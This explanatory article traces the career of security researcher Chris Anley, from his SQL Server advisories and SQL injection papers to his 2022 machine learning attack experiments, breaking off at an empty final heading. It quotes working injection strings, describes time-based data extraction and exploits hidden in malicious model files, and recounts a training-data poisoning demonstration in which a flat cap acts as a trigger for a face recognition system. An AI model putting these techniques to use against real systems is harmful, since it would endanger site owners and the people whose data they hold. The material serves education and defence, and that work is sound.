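# Chris Anley's career, from exploit research and NGSSoftware to chief scientist of NCC Group

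## From penetration tester to chief scientist of NCC Group

Chris Anley is a British computer security researcher and the chief scientist of NCC Group, a Manchester cyber security company listed on the London Stock Exchange. He has tested software for weaknesses since 1996. In 2001 he co-founded NGSSoftware, which made its name by finding flaws in databases, and he joined NCC Group when it bought the firm in 2008. His best-known writings are a co-written manual on exploiting software and two 2002 papers on SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites. He has since published on the security of machine learning and given evidence to Parliament.

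### Testers, researchers and advisories

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability. In a penetration test, a client pays a tester to attack its systems and report the vulnerabilities before criminals find them. In a security code review, the tester instead reads the program's source code, which can reveal flaws that are hard to reach by probing from outside.

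Some of these flaws have little to do with programming errors in the usual sense. In *NCC Group says human testers still vital in AI security*, Mitchell (2026) reported an example from Steven van der Baan, a consultant at NCC Group. Automated tools had found nothing significant in an online shop's checkout, but a penetration tester then noticed that the site would accept the same discount code repeatedly. Van der Baan was arguing for human testing, which his employer sells, but his example fairly represents a penetration tester's work.

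A vulnerability researcher does similar work on a product rather than on one client's system. A flaw in a widely used database program exposes everyone who runs it. Researchers usually warn them through an advisory, a short public notice explaining which versions have the flaw, how serious it is, how it works and what to do about it. They commonly tell the maker first and publish the advisory once a patch, or software fix, is ready.

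### The SQL Server flaws of 2000 and 2001

One of Anley's advisories is a good example. @stake, a security consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sent it on 1 December 2000 to Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers announced flaws. *SQL Server 2000 Extended Stored Procedure Vulnerability* (Anley, 2000) reported weaknesses in four functions of Microsoft's database program. It begins with the product, the exact version, the author, the status of Microsoft's response and a one-line summary of the severity: "An attacker can execute arbitrary code on the server."

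SQL Server lets a database query call ready-made functions, which Microsoft named extended stored procedures, such as one that lists the folders on a disk. Four others had a fixed amount of memory for the text a user passed to them, and longer text spilled into the adjacent memory, an error known as a buffer overflow. In three of the four, the excess overwrote a saved return address, the program's record of where to continue after a function finishes. An attacker could use the text to replace that address and send the processor to machine code hidden in the same text. In the fourth, long text crashed the whole database server. On a default installation, any database user could call all four, and the attacker's code ran with the rights of a local administrator.

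In the last part of the advisory, Anley linked to demonstration code and to Microsoft's patch, and told administrators to install the patch and to stop ordinary users from calling the procedures unless they needed to. He also listed each flaw's identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures project, which gives flaws standard names so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

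About fifteen minutes earlier, @stake had posted a companion piece by David Litchfield, who would become important in Anley's career. In *Microsoft SQL Server extended stored procedure vulnerability*, Litchfield (2000) covered four more procedures with the same kind of flaw and explained in more detail how to build an exploit. After the overflow, one of the processor's registers (small stores inside the chip) holds the location of the attacker's text, so the attacker needs to find an existing instruction that means "jump to wherever this register points". Litchfield looked for one in the library file that contained the flaw, because updates to SQL Server 7 had not changed that file and a single exploit would work on all of them. The file had no such instruction, but it had one that jumped to where a second register pointed, just past the overwritten address, at bytes the attacker controlled.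 Two bytes placed there were enough to make the jump Litchfield had originally wanted.

A year later, on 20 December 2001, @stake published another advisory on the same product, *Multiple overflow and format string vulnerabilities in Microsoft SQL Server* (Anley and Wysopal, 2001). It described three functions that build a message from a template, in which placeholders mark where values go and how many characters they take up. Two of the functions wrote past the end of their memory when a placeholder specified too great a length. One of these also accepted placeholders that let an attacker overwrite an address of their choosing, a weakness called a format string vulnerability. The third function would run code hidden in a specially made message. Anley and Wysopal pointed out that a firewall might not protect the database, since an attacker could often reach it through a badly written website.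 This route is called SQL injection, and Anley wrote about it at length the following year.

In the later paper, *Advanced SQL Injection In SQL Server Applications*, Anley (2002) cited all three advisories and remarked that the attacks in them were "mostly discovered by the author". The bylines roughly support this. Of eleven vulnerable functions, four appeared under his name alone, three under his and Wysopal's, and four under Litchfield's, so he has a majority only if the shared ones are counted.

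The advisories are also the best evidence of where he worked. Anley gave an @stake email address in December 2000, so he almost certainly worked for the firm then. He had probably left by December 2001, when he gave a private address while Wysopal gave an @stake one. His job title there and the dates he joined and left are unknown. It is also unclear where he worked in the previous four years. NCC Group's staff profile, *Chris Anley*, gives 1996 as the start of his testing work but names no employer for that period.

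### NGSSoftware

Litchfield had joined @stake when it bought his company, Cerberus Information Security, in July 2000. He soon left to found Next Generation Security Software (NGSSoftware) with his father, his brother Mark and three colleagues from @stake. Anley was presumably one of the three, because the author note in *The Shellcoder's Handbook*, by Anley, Heasman and colleagues, describes him as "a founder and director" of the firm. NCC Group later gave the founding year as 2001.

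David Litchfield led the company and was its best-known researcher. A trade magazine named him and Mark the world's best bug hunters in 2003. John Heasman, Anley's co-author, became director of research. The company specialised in databases. According to the same author note, Anley himself had found flaws in products including Oracle, SQL Server, IBM DB2, Sybase and MySQL, along with Windows and the encryption program PGP.

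According to NCC Group's *Third leading security and testing operation acquired* (2008), the firm sold services including penetration tests, assessments of applications and networks, evaluation of cryptography, checks on wireless networks and BlackBerry phones, forensics, and the tests that the payment card industry requires. It also sold software, developed by its research department, that customers could use to audit and protect their own systems, and it supplied government agencies with what NCC Group called "strategic intelligence services".

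NGSSoftware gave research away in a steady stream of papers and numbered advisories, though none of this work obliged it to. A typical example, Litchfield's *Extended Stored Procedure Privilege Upgrade* (2002), describes three SQL Server procedures that let a user with few rights run queries with the rights of the server's own account. One motive appears in the author note to Anley's *More Advanced SQL Injection*, the second of the 2002 papers: when he was not auditing software or websites, he wrote papers "that help folks do it for themselves". There was surely a commercial motive too, since every advisory put the company's name in front of people who buy penetration tests. Research and client work also helped each other. Anley recalled that he and Litchfield first discovered one of the techniques in his SQL injection paper, reading a database's contents through its error messages, during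 a penetration test.

Publication could also help attackers, as NGSSoftware learned. In July 2002 Litchfield presented exploit code for another buffer overflow in SQL Server 2000 at the Black Hat security conference. In January 2003 somebody used that code as the template for SQL Slammer, a worm that spread by itself between database servers. Microsoft had released a patch the previous summer, but many administrators had not installed it. Slammer is a strong argument against publishing working exploit code, but a weaker one against publishing advisories, because administrators who never hear of a flaw have no reason to hurry to install the patch.

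### The sale to NCC Group

NCC Group's *Our History* traces the buyer to the National Computing Centre, a British body of the 1960s, from which its managers bought it out in 1999. Its main business was software escrow, which meant holding copies of a supplier's source code so that customers could still get it if the supplier failed. Escrow brought in half of the group's revenue in the year to May 2008, and the company was expanding into security testing through acquisitions.

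On 27 November 2008 NCC Group announced to the stock exchange that it had bought NGSSoftware for up to £10.0m in cash. It would pay up to £5.2m at completion, depending on how much cash the firm held, and up to £4.8m more if the business performed well enough. In the year to 31 May 2008 NGSSoftware had revenue of £5.2m and, according to unaudited management accounts, a profit before tax of £0.5m. The full price was almost twice that year's revenue and about twenty times its profit. NCC Group expected profit to grow, with the firm contributing over £0.9m in its first twelve months under the new owner.

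The purchase mainly brought NCC Group more staff. NGSSoftware employed 52 people, 37 of them testers, at its base in Sutton, Surrey, and at offices in the United States, Australia and Scotland. Its clients included Microsoft, whose database Anley and Litchfield had spent years examining for security flaws. The purchase also strengthened NCC Group's position in CHECK, a scheme under which approved companies test government systems and team leaders must pass a practical examination. Rob Cotton, the chief executive, said that the group now had the largest CHECK team in Europe. In its results the next summer, *Continued solid organic and acquisitive growth drive profits up 19%* (2009), NCC Group credited NGSSoftware with adding technical expertise, forensics and research to what the group could offer.

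NCC Group left the new business to run autonomously within its Assurance Testing division, and the existing managers stayed. The announcement does not list them, though Anley, as a director, was presumably included. NCC Group's history page dates the purchase to November 2007, which conflicts with the stock exchange announcement. The announcement is more reliable because it was made at the time. The history page also dates the purchase of iSEC Partners, an American testing firm, to October 2009, a year earlier than the date in NCC Group's *Annual Report 2011* (2011).

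NGSSoftware kept its separate identity for a few years. In July 2010 NCC Group (2010) reported that it had made the final payment for NGSSoftware and had merged the firm with SecureTest, a testing company it already owned, under the name NGS Secure. The two teams often worked on the same projects, and clients had been playing one off against the other. In 2011 the group was still trading as NGS, mainly in Europe, and as iSEC Partners in North America. In its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2012), NCC Group treated North America, with its iSEC brand, as an exception, which suggests that the group's own name was replacing NGS elsewhere. It is uncertain exactly when the NGS name went out of use.

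### Chief scientist

Anley stayed on, and at some point moved from running a company to a scientific post. In August 2016 NCC Group listed him as "chief technical scientist" on its web page for the second edition of his book, *The Shellcoder's Handbook* by Anley, Heasman and colleagues (2007). By September 2023 he was "Chief Scientist", the title given in *Security of large language models (LLMs)* (2023), NCC Group's notice of his evidence to a House of Lords committee. He still held that title when he appeared before another parliamentary committee in February 2026 (NCC Group, 2026). It is unclear whether the change of title was a promotion, or in what year he first became a chief scientist of either kind.

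According to NCC Group, the chief scientist "shapes and supports" the company's research programmes around the world and does his own research into new and complex threats. NCC Group's *Andy Davis* says that Davis, the global research director, sets the research strategy and governs what the researchers publish. Anley therefore appears to be a senior researcher with a public role rather than the manager of the research department. His profile lists public policy and AI alongside his older subjects, application security and vulnerability research, and names news outlets that have featured him, including The Independent and the radio station LBC.

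The profile is also an advertisement, since NCC Group sells the time of people like Anley. It calls him "one of the industry's most respected security researchers" and his papers "foundational". Its statement that he has carried out "thousands" of penetration tests, code audits and design reviews is more specific but no easier to check, because clients seldom let anyone publish the results. Even two thousand in thirty years would average more than one a week, which is possible if many were short or if he shared them with a team.

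## SQL injection papers and The Shellcoder's Handbook

To exploit the SQL Server flaws in Anley's advisories, an attacker needed a way to send the database a query, and many websites provided one. In *New SQL Injection Whitepaper*, posted to Bugtraq on 31 January 2002, Anley (2002) announced his paper on the subject and said that at least half of the sites he had audited were vulnerable to some form of SQL injection. He gave no count, and sites whose owners pay for an audit are not a random sample, but even a much lower figure would have been alarming.

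### The login page

SQL, or Structured Query Language, is the language that programs use to give commands to most databases. The main example in Anley's paper is a website with a login page. The site's code takes the name and password that a visitor types and pastes them into a command. For a user named Fred, the result is:

```
select * from users where username = 'fred' and password = 'sesame'
```

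The database searches its table of users for a row with both values, and the site lets the visitor in if there is one. The single quotation marks show where each value begins and ends. But the database receives the whole command as one piece of text, with nothing to distinguish the programmer's words from the visitor's. If a visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the value early, and the database treats whatever comes next as part of the command.

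Suppose the visitor types `admin'--` as the username and leaves the password blank:

```
select * from users where username = 'admin'--' and password = ''
```

Two hyphens start a comment in SQL Server, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and the visitor logs in as the administrator. Typing `' or 1=1--` works without a valid username. Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches, and the site logs the visitor in as the first user in the table. A semicolon ends one command and begins another, so the visitor can add a new command, such as one that deletes the table.

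Anley's sample page connects to the database through `sa`, SQL Server's administrator account. He showed how an attacker could go beyond the login page of such a site to run programs on the server, read its files and query other databases linked to it. In one demonstration, which he admitted was "somewhat spurious", the server speaks a pun on a badly translated line from a video game.

### Reading data through error messages

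The login page only shows whether a login succeeded, so an attacker who wants to copy the data needs another way to see it. In 2002 Microsoft's web software sent database error messages to the visitor's browser by default, and these messages could reveal almost everything in the database.

An attacker first submits a faulty query, and the error message reveals the name of a column in the table. Adding that column to the next query reveals another, and so on until the errors stop. The attacker can then ask for a username where the database expects a whole number. The database cannot convert the name and includes it in the error message: "Syntax error converting the varchar value 'admin'". The attacker next asks for the first username alphabetically after "admin", and later for each user's password. Anley also showed how to join all the usernames and passwords into one string, so that a single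 error message reveals them all.

### Second-order injection

Programmers often tried to prevent SQL injection by doubling every quotation mark a visitor typed, a form of escaping that makes SQL Server read the mark as an ordinary character inside a value. Escaping stops the attacks on the login page, but Anley described several ways around it. Numbers in a query have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker can add commands after a number without typing a quotation mark. Length limits can also undo the escaping. If a site doubles the marks and then cuts the text to 16 characters, it can remove one mark of a pair.

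Second-order injection is subtler. An attacker registers an account with the username `admin'--`. The site escapes the quotation mark, the database stores the name exactly as the attacker typed it, and nothing goes wrong. Later the attacker asks to change the password. The site fetches the stored name, which has a single quotation mark again, and pastes it into this command:

```
update users set password = 'password' where username = 'admin'--'
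```

The database changes the real administrator's password, and the attacker can log in with it. The programmer escaped text from the browser but trusted text from the site's own database. Anley thought that most large applications that relied on escaping had this problem, again without giving figures. He pointed out that dangerous text could also enter a database in other ways, such as through an email interface or an error log.

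### Using time to send data

Some readers of the January paper asked whether they could solve the problem by turning off error messages. In his follow-up of 18 June 2002, Anley replied that this was "extremely unsafe", because an attacker could infer the data from how long a page took to load.

SQL Server has a command, `waitfor delay`, that makes it pause. An attacker can make the pause conditional, for example by telling the database to wait five seconds if the website is using the administrator account. Almost all websites waited for the database before sending a page, so the attacker could tell whether the condition was true by timing the response.

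Yes-or-no answers are enough to copy any text, because a computer stores each letter as a series of ones and zeros, called bits. The letter "a" is 01100001. The attacker asks eight questions, one for each bit, and the server pauses for each of the three ones. At five seconds per bit this would be very slow, but the attacker can ask many questions at once. In Anley's tests, a server could handle 32 simultaneous questions with a four-second delay, which gives one byte (eight bits) per second. About one bit in 2,000 was wrong.

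Anley wrote that this was enough to copy a database of passwords or credit card numbers in a couple of hours. The database would have to be small, since two hours at one byte per second gives 7,200 characters, or 450 card numbers of 16 digits. About 29 bits would be wrong, but the attacker could find them by repeating the queries. The speed could also be higher than in his tests. He reckoned that websites could typically make hundreds of simultaneous requests to their databases, and a query about a zero bit returns without delay.

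Blocking the word `waitfor` would not help much, since any slow query can replace it. Anley found that a simple loop counting to about 720,000 kept a server of that era busy for five seconds. When he announced the paper, he asked Bugtraq's readers for other examples of time used as a communication channel. He thought the technique was powerful because designers of defences tended to overlook time.

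### What Anley originated

SQL injection was already known when Anley first wrote about it, and he called the technique "common" in his first paper. IEEE's *Sql Injection* dates the technique's recognition as a significant threat to the late 1990s, and Jeff Forristal had described such attacks in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. Anley and Litchfield discovered the error-message technique together, and Litchfield published it first. Anley's contribution in print was an explanation of the mechanism full enough for readers to devise their own variations.

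It is less certain who discovered second-order injection. Anley gave an early, clear account of it but did not say that he had found it. His best claim to originality is the time-delay technique, which he described as novel in the June paper, though his request for other examples suggests he was unsure whether anyone else had used time in a similar way.

### Defences in 2002 and now

In January Anley concentrated on checking input. He compared altering dangerous text, rejecting text known to be dangerous, and accepting only text known to be safe. He preferred to combine the last two, but real names make this awkward. The surname Bassington-Bassington needs a hyphen, but two hyphens in a row start a comment in SQL. He thought the most secure policy was not to allow apostrophes, even for names like O'Brien.

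A parameterised query avoids the difficulty. The programmer sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's values separately. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database treats a quotation mark in a value, such as the apostrophe in O'Brien, as an ordinary character. Anley wrote in January that this usually made SQL injection impossible, but he mentioned it while discussing stored procedures, which are queries saved in the database, and left it out of his section on defences. In June he included it in his list of best practices, but still warned against relying on any single defence, since somebody might find a way around it.

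Security guidance now generally puts parameterised queries first and treats input checks as a supplement. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security advice, says that checking input is not a complete defence, because many applications need special characters. The website of Cornucopia, a security card game, repeats this advice and adds a warning about table and column names, which programmers cannot make safe by escaping. Parameters cannot replace these names either, since they only fill in values. In February 2026, GCVE's vulnerability database recorded a critical flaw in FacturaScripts, an accounting program, in the part of a query that names the column to sort by. Anley's caution about single defences was therefore sensible, although he was worried about undiscovered attacks rather than this gap.

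He also recommended giving a website's database account as few rights as possible, which is still standard advice. In June he showed that an attacker with a low-privileged account could still use the server to guess its own administrator password, at about 40 guesses per second. At that rate, trying every eight-character password made from the 38 characters in his sample script would take more than 3,000 years, but trying every four-character one would take less than 15 hours. The attack was only practical against short or obvious passwords, so Anley told administrators to use strong ones on every SQL server, including those inside the company network.

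Anley ended the June paper by predicting that SQL injection would be around "for a long time to come". He was right, though its current importance depends on the measure. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) puts injection of all kinds fifth, down from third in 2021, and describes SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of flaw catalogued in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and puts SQL injection second, up from third.

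OWASP's list starts mainly from the share of tested applications that have a flaw, while MITRE's uses 39,080 published records of individual vulnerabilities. SQL injection can therefore be rare among tested applications and still be one of the flaws that researchers report most often. If OWASP's description is accurate, SQL injection has become much less common since Anley found it in half the sites he audited, although the two groups of sites are hardly comparable.

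Zorz reported in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (September 2026) that CISA, the American government's cyber security agency, wanted software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source instead of leaving defenders to cope with them. In 2002 Anley also wrote that the best protection was to remove the problem "at source", but he meant by checking input. Parameterised queries are closer to what CISA wants, because a programmer who uses them throughout does not have to recognise dangerous text.

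### The Shellcoder's Handbook

SQL injection works because a database treats a visitor's text as part of a command. *The Shellcoder's Handbook*, Anley's best-known book, is about the same mistake at a lower level, in the memory of a running program. Wiley describes the second edition, by Anley and colleagues, as "about code and data and what happens when the two become confused".

The first edition of The Shellcoder's Handbook came out in April 2004 with seven authors: Jack Koziol, Dave Aitel, David Litchfield, Anley, Sinan Eren, Neel Mehta and Riley Hassell. The second followed in August 2007 with four: Anley, John Heasman, Felix "FX" Lindner and Gerardo Richarte. Anley was the only author of both, and he moved from fourth place to first. Wiley advertised the second edition as 40 per cent new. It added material on Mac OS X, Windows Vista and Cisco's network operating system, IOS. In his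 acknowledgements, Anley thanked the earlier authors among the people who had made the book possible, presumably because much of their text remained. It is unclear which chapters he wrote.

The simplest case in the book is the stack overflow, the kind of buffer overflow behind most of the SQL Server flaws that Anley and Litchfield reported in 2000. The stack is the part of memory where a program keeps its return addresses and many of its buffers. Suppose a function reserves eight bytes for a name, followed by a four-byte saved pointer and a four-byte return address. If the program does not check the length, a 16-byte name fills the buffer and overwrites both the pointer and the return address. The last four bytes of the name become the new return address, so whoever supplied them controls where the processor goes when the function returns.

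The attacker usually wants the processor to run shellcode, a short piece of machine code supplied as part of the input. The word comes from its original purpose of opening a shell, or command prompt, with full control of the machine. Neither idea was new in 2004. *Chapter 2. Stack Overflows* credits a 1996 Phrack article by Aleph One with the first clear public explanation, and adds that people had shared the knowledge privately for at least a decade before that.

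In the chapter on shellcode, Anley and colleagues argue that it is worth learning to write because a researcher can be certain that a vulnerability is exploitable only by exploiting it. They complain that many people say whether a flaw is exploitable without trying. Anley had already found a good example of this. Many Windows programs convert text to a form of Unicode that uses two bytes for each character, and for ordinary English letters the second byte is zero. An attacker's shellcode would therefore arrive with a zero after every byte, which ruins most machine code, so researchers often assumed that a flaw in handling the converted text could only crash the program.

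In *Creating Arbitrary Shellcode In Unicode Expanded Strings*, Anley (2002) showed they were wrong, three weeks before he announced his first SQL injection paper. His method uses two pieces of code. The first consists only of instructions that still work with the zeros in place, and it replaces the zeros in the second with the missing bytes so that the second can run normally. He named this the "Venetian" exploit, presumably because it closes the gaps like the slats of a blind.

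Other researchers took it up quickly. Corelan, a website that teaches exploit writing, credits the paper with disproving the old assumption and giving rise to the term "Venetian shellcode", and mentions a January 2003 Phrack article on the subject. The Black Hat slides for a 2004 talk by Lindner, *Practical Win32 and UNICODE exploitation*, also cover the technique. Lindner became Anley's co-author three years later.

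By 2007 operating systems and compilers had acquired defences against overflows. Some placed a secret value in front of the return address and checked it before the function finished, while others stopped the processor from running code on the stack. Anley and colleagues pointed out that these defences make a successful exploit less likely but leave the vulnerability in place. Parameterised queries, by contrast, remove the SQL injection flaw itself. Memory errors have not disappeared, and MITRE's 2025 list ranks writing outside a buffer fifth and three more specific kinds of buffer overflow 11th, 14th and 16th.

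Anley also co-wrote *The Database Hacker's Handbook* (2005) with Litchfield, Heasman and Bill Grindlay. It covers attacking and defending the main database products. The "About the Authors" section in the second edition of *The Shellcoder's Handbook* mentions the database book only in Heasman's biography.

The Shellcoder's Handbook, by Anley and colleagues, taught people to write exploits, and its first edition "caused some raised eyebrows in the technical community", according to a press quotation in a bookseller's listing. Robert Bruen highly recommended the book in a May 2004 review for an IEEE security newsletter and thought that with a little work it would make an excellent textbook for a course in writing exploits. Stanford has a copy of Anley's first SQL injection paper in the online folder for the spring 2007 session of CS155, its computer security course.

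## The turn to machine learning security

In The Daily Swig's *Take threats against machine learning systems seriously, security firm warns*, Anley explained why he turned to machine learning. He said that from about 2015, NCC Group's customers deployed more and more machine learning systems. Academics had already written a good deal about attacking them, but there was little practical discussion. The early uses were niche, but by the time of the interview, customers also used machine learning to recommend content, classify text and run support chatbots.

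Colleagues at NCC Group had written about the subject before him. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis, 2017) summarised published attacks, such as stickers that stop a car from recognising a stop sign, and listed questions to ask before installing a machine learning system. It reported no original experiments. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Anley, 2022), which NCC Group released on 6 July 2022, combines a survey of the literature with experiments and with faults that the company's testers had found in customers' systems.

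In machine learning, a programmer collects examples, such as thousands of labelled photographs, instead of writing rules as in ordinary programming. The programmer then runs a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers match the labels. The examples are called the training data, and the model consists of the adjusted numbers and a description of the calculation that uses them. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Given a new photograph, it produces a confidence score for each class, such as 73 per cent for one breed of dog, and the scores normally add up to 100 per cent.

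### Models as code

Anley warned that the file containing a machine learning model can often hold instructions as well as data. Many machine learning libraries for Python save models with a tool called pickle, which can store almost any Python object. While the computer rebuilds the stored objects, a pickle file can make it call functions chosen by whoever made the file. Loading a malicious file is therefore enough to run the attacker's code, even if nobody ever uses the model. Keras, another library, gave attackers a second route, because a layer of a model could be any function its author wrote.

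NCC Group had exploited the file formats of several major libraries, typically to get a remote command prompt on the machine that loaded the model. Anley did not publish the exploit code, although he had linked to exploit code in his 2000 SQL Server advisory.

The attacker still has to get the file loaded. Training is expensive, so many developers download finished models from public collections, where anyone can upload one. Some applications build the model's file name from text supplied by a user, which an attacker can change to point to a file uploaded elsewhere on the site. A third route is the software that spreads training over several machines. The TensorFlow and MXNet versions accepted work from anyone who could reach them. The makers acknowledged this in their documentation and relied on firewalls to keep strangers out. Anley objected that training machines often share a cloud network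 with the live product.

Anley acknowledged that the libraries' makers had documented these mechanisms to some extent, but thought that few people in machine learning understood the consequences. The problem is the same confusion of code and data that *The Shellcoder's Handbook* describes, but here the library runs the code by design, not because of a programmer's memory error. He advised treating a downloaded model like downloaded software, by checking where it came from, using cryptographic signatures to detect tampering, and scanning it for malware.

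### Fooling a classifier

Anley also reproduced four published attacks on a small scale. The first was adversarial perturbation, in which small changes to an input make a model give a wrong answer that the attacker chose.

His program started with a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, which a classifier had identified with 73 per cent confidence. It added random noise to 5 per cent of the pixels and checked whether the score for "golf cart" had gone up. If it had, the program kept the change and continued from the new picture. After four failures it halved the share of pixels. In about three minutes the classifier labelled the picture a golf cart with 99 per cent confidence.

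The altered picture was quite noisy. A more careful version of the attack went through the picture pixel by pixel, making the smallest change that helped. It changed the classification from hamster (90 per cent) to burrito (99 per cent) with much less visible damage.

Anley described this as a replication of a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, but he reproduced their result with a cruder method. They used the model's gradients, which are calculated from its internal numbers and show how to change each pixel to the greatest effect. Anley's program needed only the confidence scores, which some online services give to any user. He did not claim to have invented the method, but thought it noteworthy that such an obvious one worked.

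### Recovering training data

Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. If a model was trained only on patients with one disease, finding that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The attack is possible because models often respond differently to records they were trained on, especially if they are overfitted, meaning they have partly memorised the training data instead of learning general patterns.

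*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that Anley used. The attacker does not know what was in the target's training data, so they train several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data of their own. Because they know which records each shadow model was trained on, they can collect its answers to records from inside and outside its training data, and train an attack model to tell the two apart. Finally, they apply the attack model to the target's answers.

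Anley invented hospital records, each with a name, age, gender, condition and treatment, and trained a target model to predict how long the patient would stay. He then trained ten shadow models and tested the attack on 8,000 records from the target's training data and 8,000 others. His results for the ten classes add up to 13,131 correct answers out of 16,000, or 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Shokri and colleagues had reached a median of 94 per cent against models trained with Google's service on shopping records, 74 per cent against Amazon's, and over 70 per cent on real hospital data from Texas. Anley rightly called his results "broadly in line" with theirs.

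However, he wrote mistakenly that the attacker trains one shadow model for each class of answer. Shokri and colleagues trained one attack model per class and chose the number of shadow models freely, using 100 for images, 20 for shopping records and 10 for Texas hospital data. The mistake does not undermine his result, since ten shadow models are a reasonable number.

An accuracy of 82 per cent overstates how useful the attack would be in practice, because half of the records in the test came from the training data. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 patients, of whom only 100 are in the training data. At Anley's error rates, the attack would correctly identify about 82 of them and wrongly identify about 1,730 others, so fewer than one in twenty of its positive answers would be right. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), a paper in Anley's bibliography,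 Jayaraman and colleagues ran the Shokri attack on shopping records and found that about a third of its positive answers were wrong. Anley also did not report how overfitted his hospital model was, so his figure is a poor guide to real hospitals.

The third attack, model inversion, recovers a typical example of one of the model's classes. Fredrikson and colleagues had used it in 2015 to reconstruct recognisable faces from a face recognition model. Anley trained a model on two people's signatures. His program started with the signature the attacker already had and altered it step by step, keeping changes that raised the model's confidence that the signature was the other person's. Without constraints, this process tends to produce noise that the model classifies confidently but people can't recognise, as in the golf cart example. To keep the pen strokes together, he allowed the program only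 to move black pixels, and only to places beside other black pixels. The result was a noisy but "reasonably recognisable" version of the target signature. He did not give a success rate.

### The flat cap

The fourth attack was data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data to control how the finished model behaves. Chen and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a face recognition system could learn to accept anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses. Anley trained a simple system to admit him and refuse everyone else, then added pictures of other people in flat tweed caps to the photographs of himself and trained it again. The new system still admitted him and refused other people without caps, but it let in almost anyone wearing one. An owner who tested it only on bareheaded people would have noticed nothing wrong. Anley gave no count here either, and the attack only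 works if the attacker can get at the training data.

These demonstrations show that a competent tester can reproduce the attacks with fairly simple programs, but not how often the attacks would succeed against a company's defended system, because Anley chose easy targets and used invented data for one of them. The Daily Swig wrote that NCC Group had recreated the attacks in real-world applications, which overstates what the paper contains. Anley was more careful, telling the site that he and his colleagues had replicated a few results "in 'demo' form" and had also carried out successful simulated attacks "on similar lines" with customers. The customer work would be much better evidence, but he gave no details. He added that the privacy attacks were practical, though less straightforward than stealing data through SQL injection.

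Anley concluded in the paper's introduction that training on sensitive data "appears to be fundamentally unsafe". That conclusion rests mostly on the academic literature, because his own privacy experiments were very small.

### Five essential papers

The paper's bibliography was so long that Anley published a shorter reading list the next day, *Five Essential Machine Learning Security Papers* (Anley, 2022). The list includes the papers by Goodfellow, Fredrikson and Chen that he had replicated, leaves out the one by Shokri, and adds two others. In the first of these, from 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied commercial models closely, and sometimes exactly, just by sending them queries and studying the answers.

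In the second, from 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word from the training data of GPT-2, an early large language model. Some contained names and phone numbers, and each passage had appeared in only one training document. This is more serious than membership inference, because the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the language models now in use, including the version of ChatGPT that Anley later tested, so the result doesn't measure how much they leak.

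### Passwords, notebooks and SQL injection

Part of the 2022 paper is about faults that have little to do with machine learning. Anley wrote that it was "extremely common" to find passwords and access keys in source code, where anyone with a copy can read them. NCC Group had seen administrators' credentials in public code repositories, in programs that companies gave to their users, and in files that websites sent to every visitor. He blamed convenience, since a secure store for credentials takes time and money, and the developer often has no authority to buy one. The owner of an exposed password has to change it as well as delete it from the code, because version control systems keep old copies. Anley had written a free tool, Code Credential Scanner, to find such passwords.

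NCC Group also regularly found unprotected notebook servers. A notebook is a web page where data scientists write and run code, so a stranger who can open one can usually run any code on the server.

SQL injection was still on the list twenty years after Anley's first paper about it. He thought machine learning applications were as prone to it as others, partly because developers wrongly believed that newer kinds of database were immune and because work on the model left less time for the website around it. Since January 2002, he had changed his first recommendation from input checks to parameterised queries. For table and column names, he recommended keeping a fixed list and using the visitor's choice only to pick an entry from it.

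### How real attackers behave

Later that year, academics and industry researchers argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that the field was worrying about the wrong attacks (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022). They wrote that criminals choose the cheapest method that works, which is rarely one of the sophisticated ones in academic papers.

Their best evidence comes from a commercial system that uses appearance to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade detection. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), all of which anyone with an image editor could do. The researchers said they could not rule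 out that some attackers had used gradients, but they thought simple editing was more likely.

The sample, however, contains only pages that the system classified with low confidence. An attack as successful as Anley's golf cart would have made the system classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have looked at it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. It also provides no evidence about membership inference or model inversion, which are used to steal information rather than evade a detector.

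Apruzzese and colleagues also described Facebook's defences against spam. Models that judge a post's content are the last of four layers, after checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Anley's golf cart program would do badly against these defences because it needs many quick attempts and an exact score after each one. He had partly allowed for this by advising companies to limit how fast users can query a model and to set alerts for unusually heavy use.

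Much of his paper is compatible with their argument. His perturbation attack used no gradients, and stolen passwords and malicious files are the sort of cheap method they had in mind. He also described the new attacks as an addition to the traditional ones, and accepted that defences could sometimes prevent them. They differ mainly in emphasis. Anley opened his conclusions with the "alarming new forms of attack" and did not estimate how likely they were or what they would cost an attacker, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues thought every threat assessment should include the cost to both attacker and defender.

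### Malicious models since 2022

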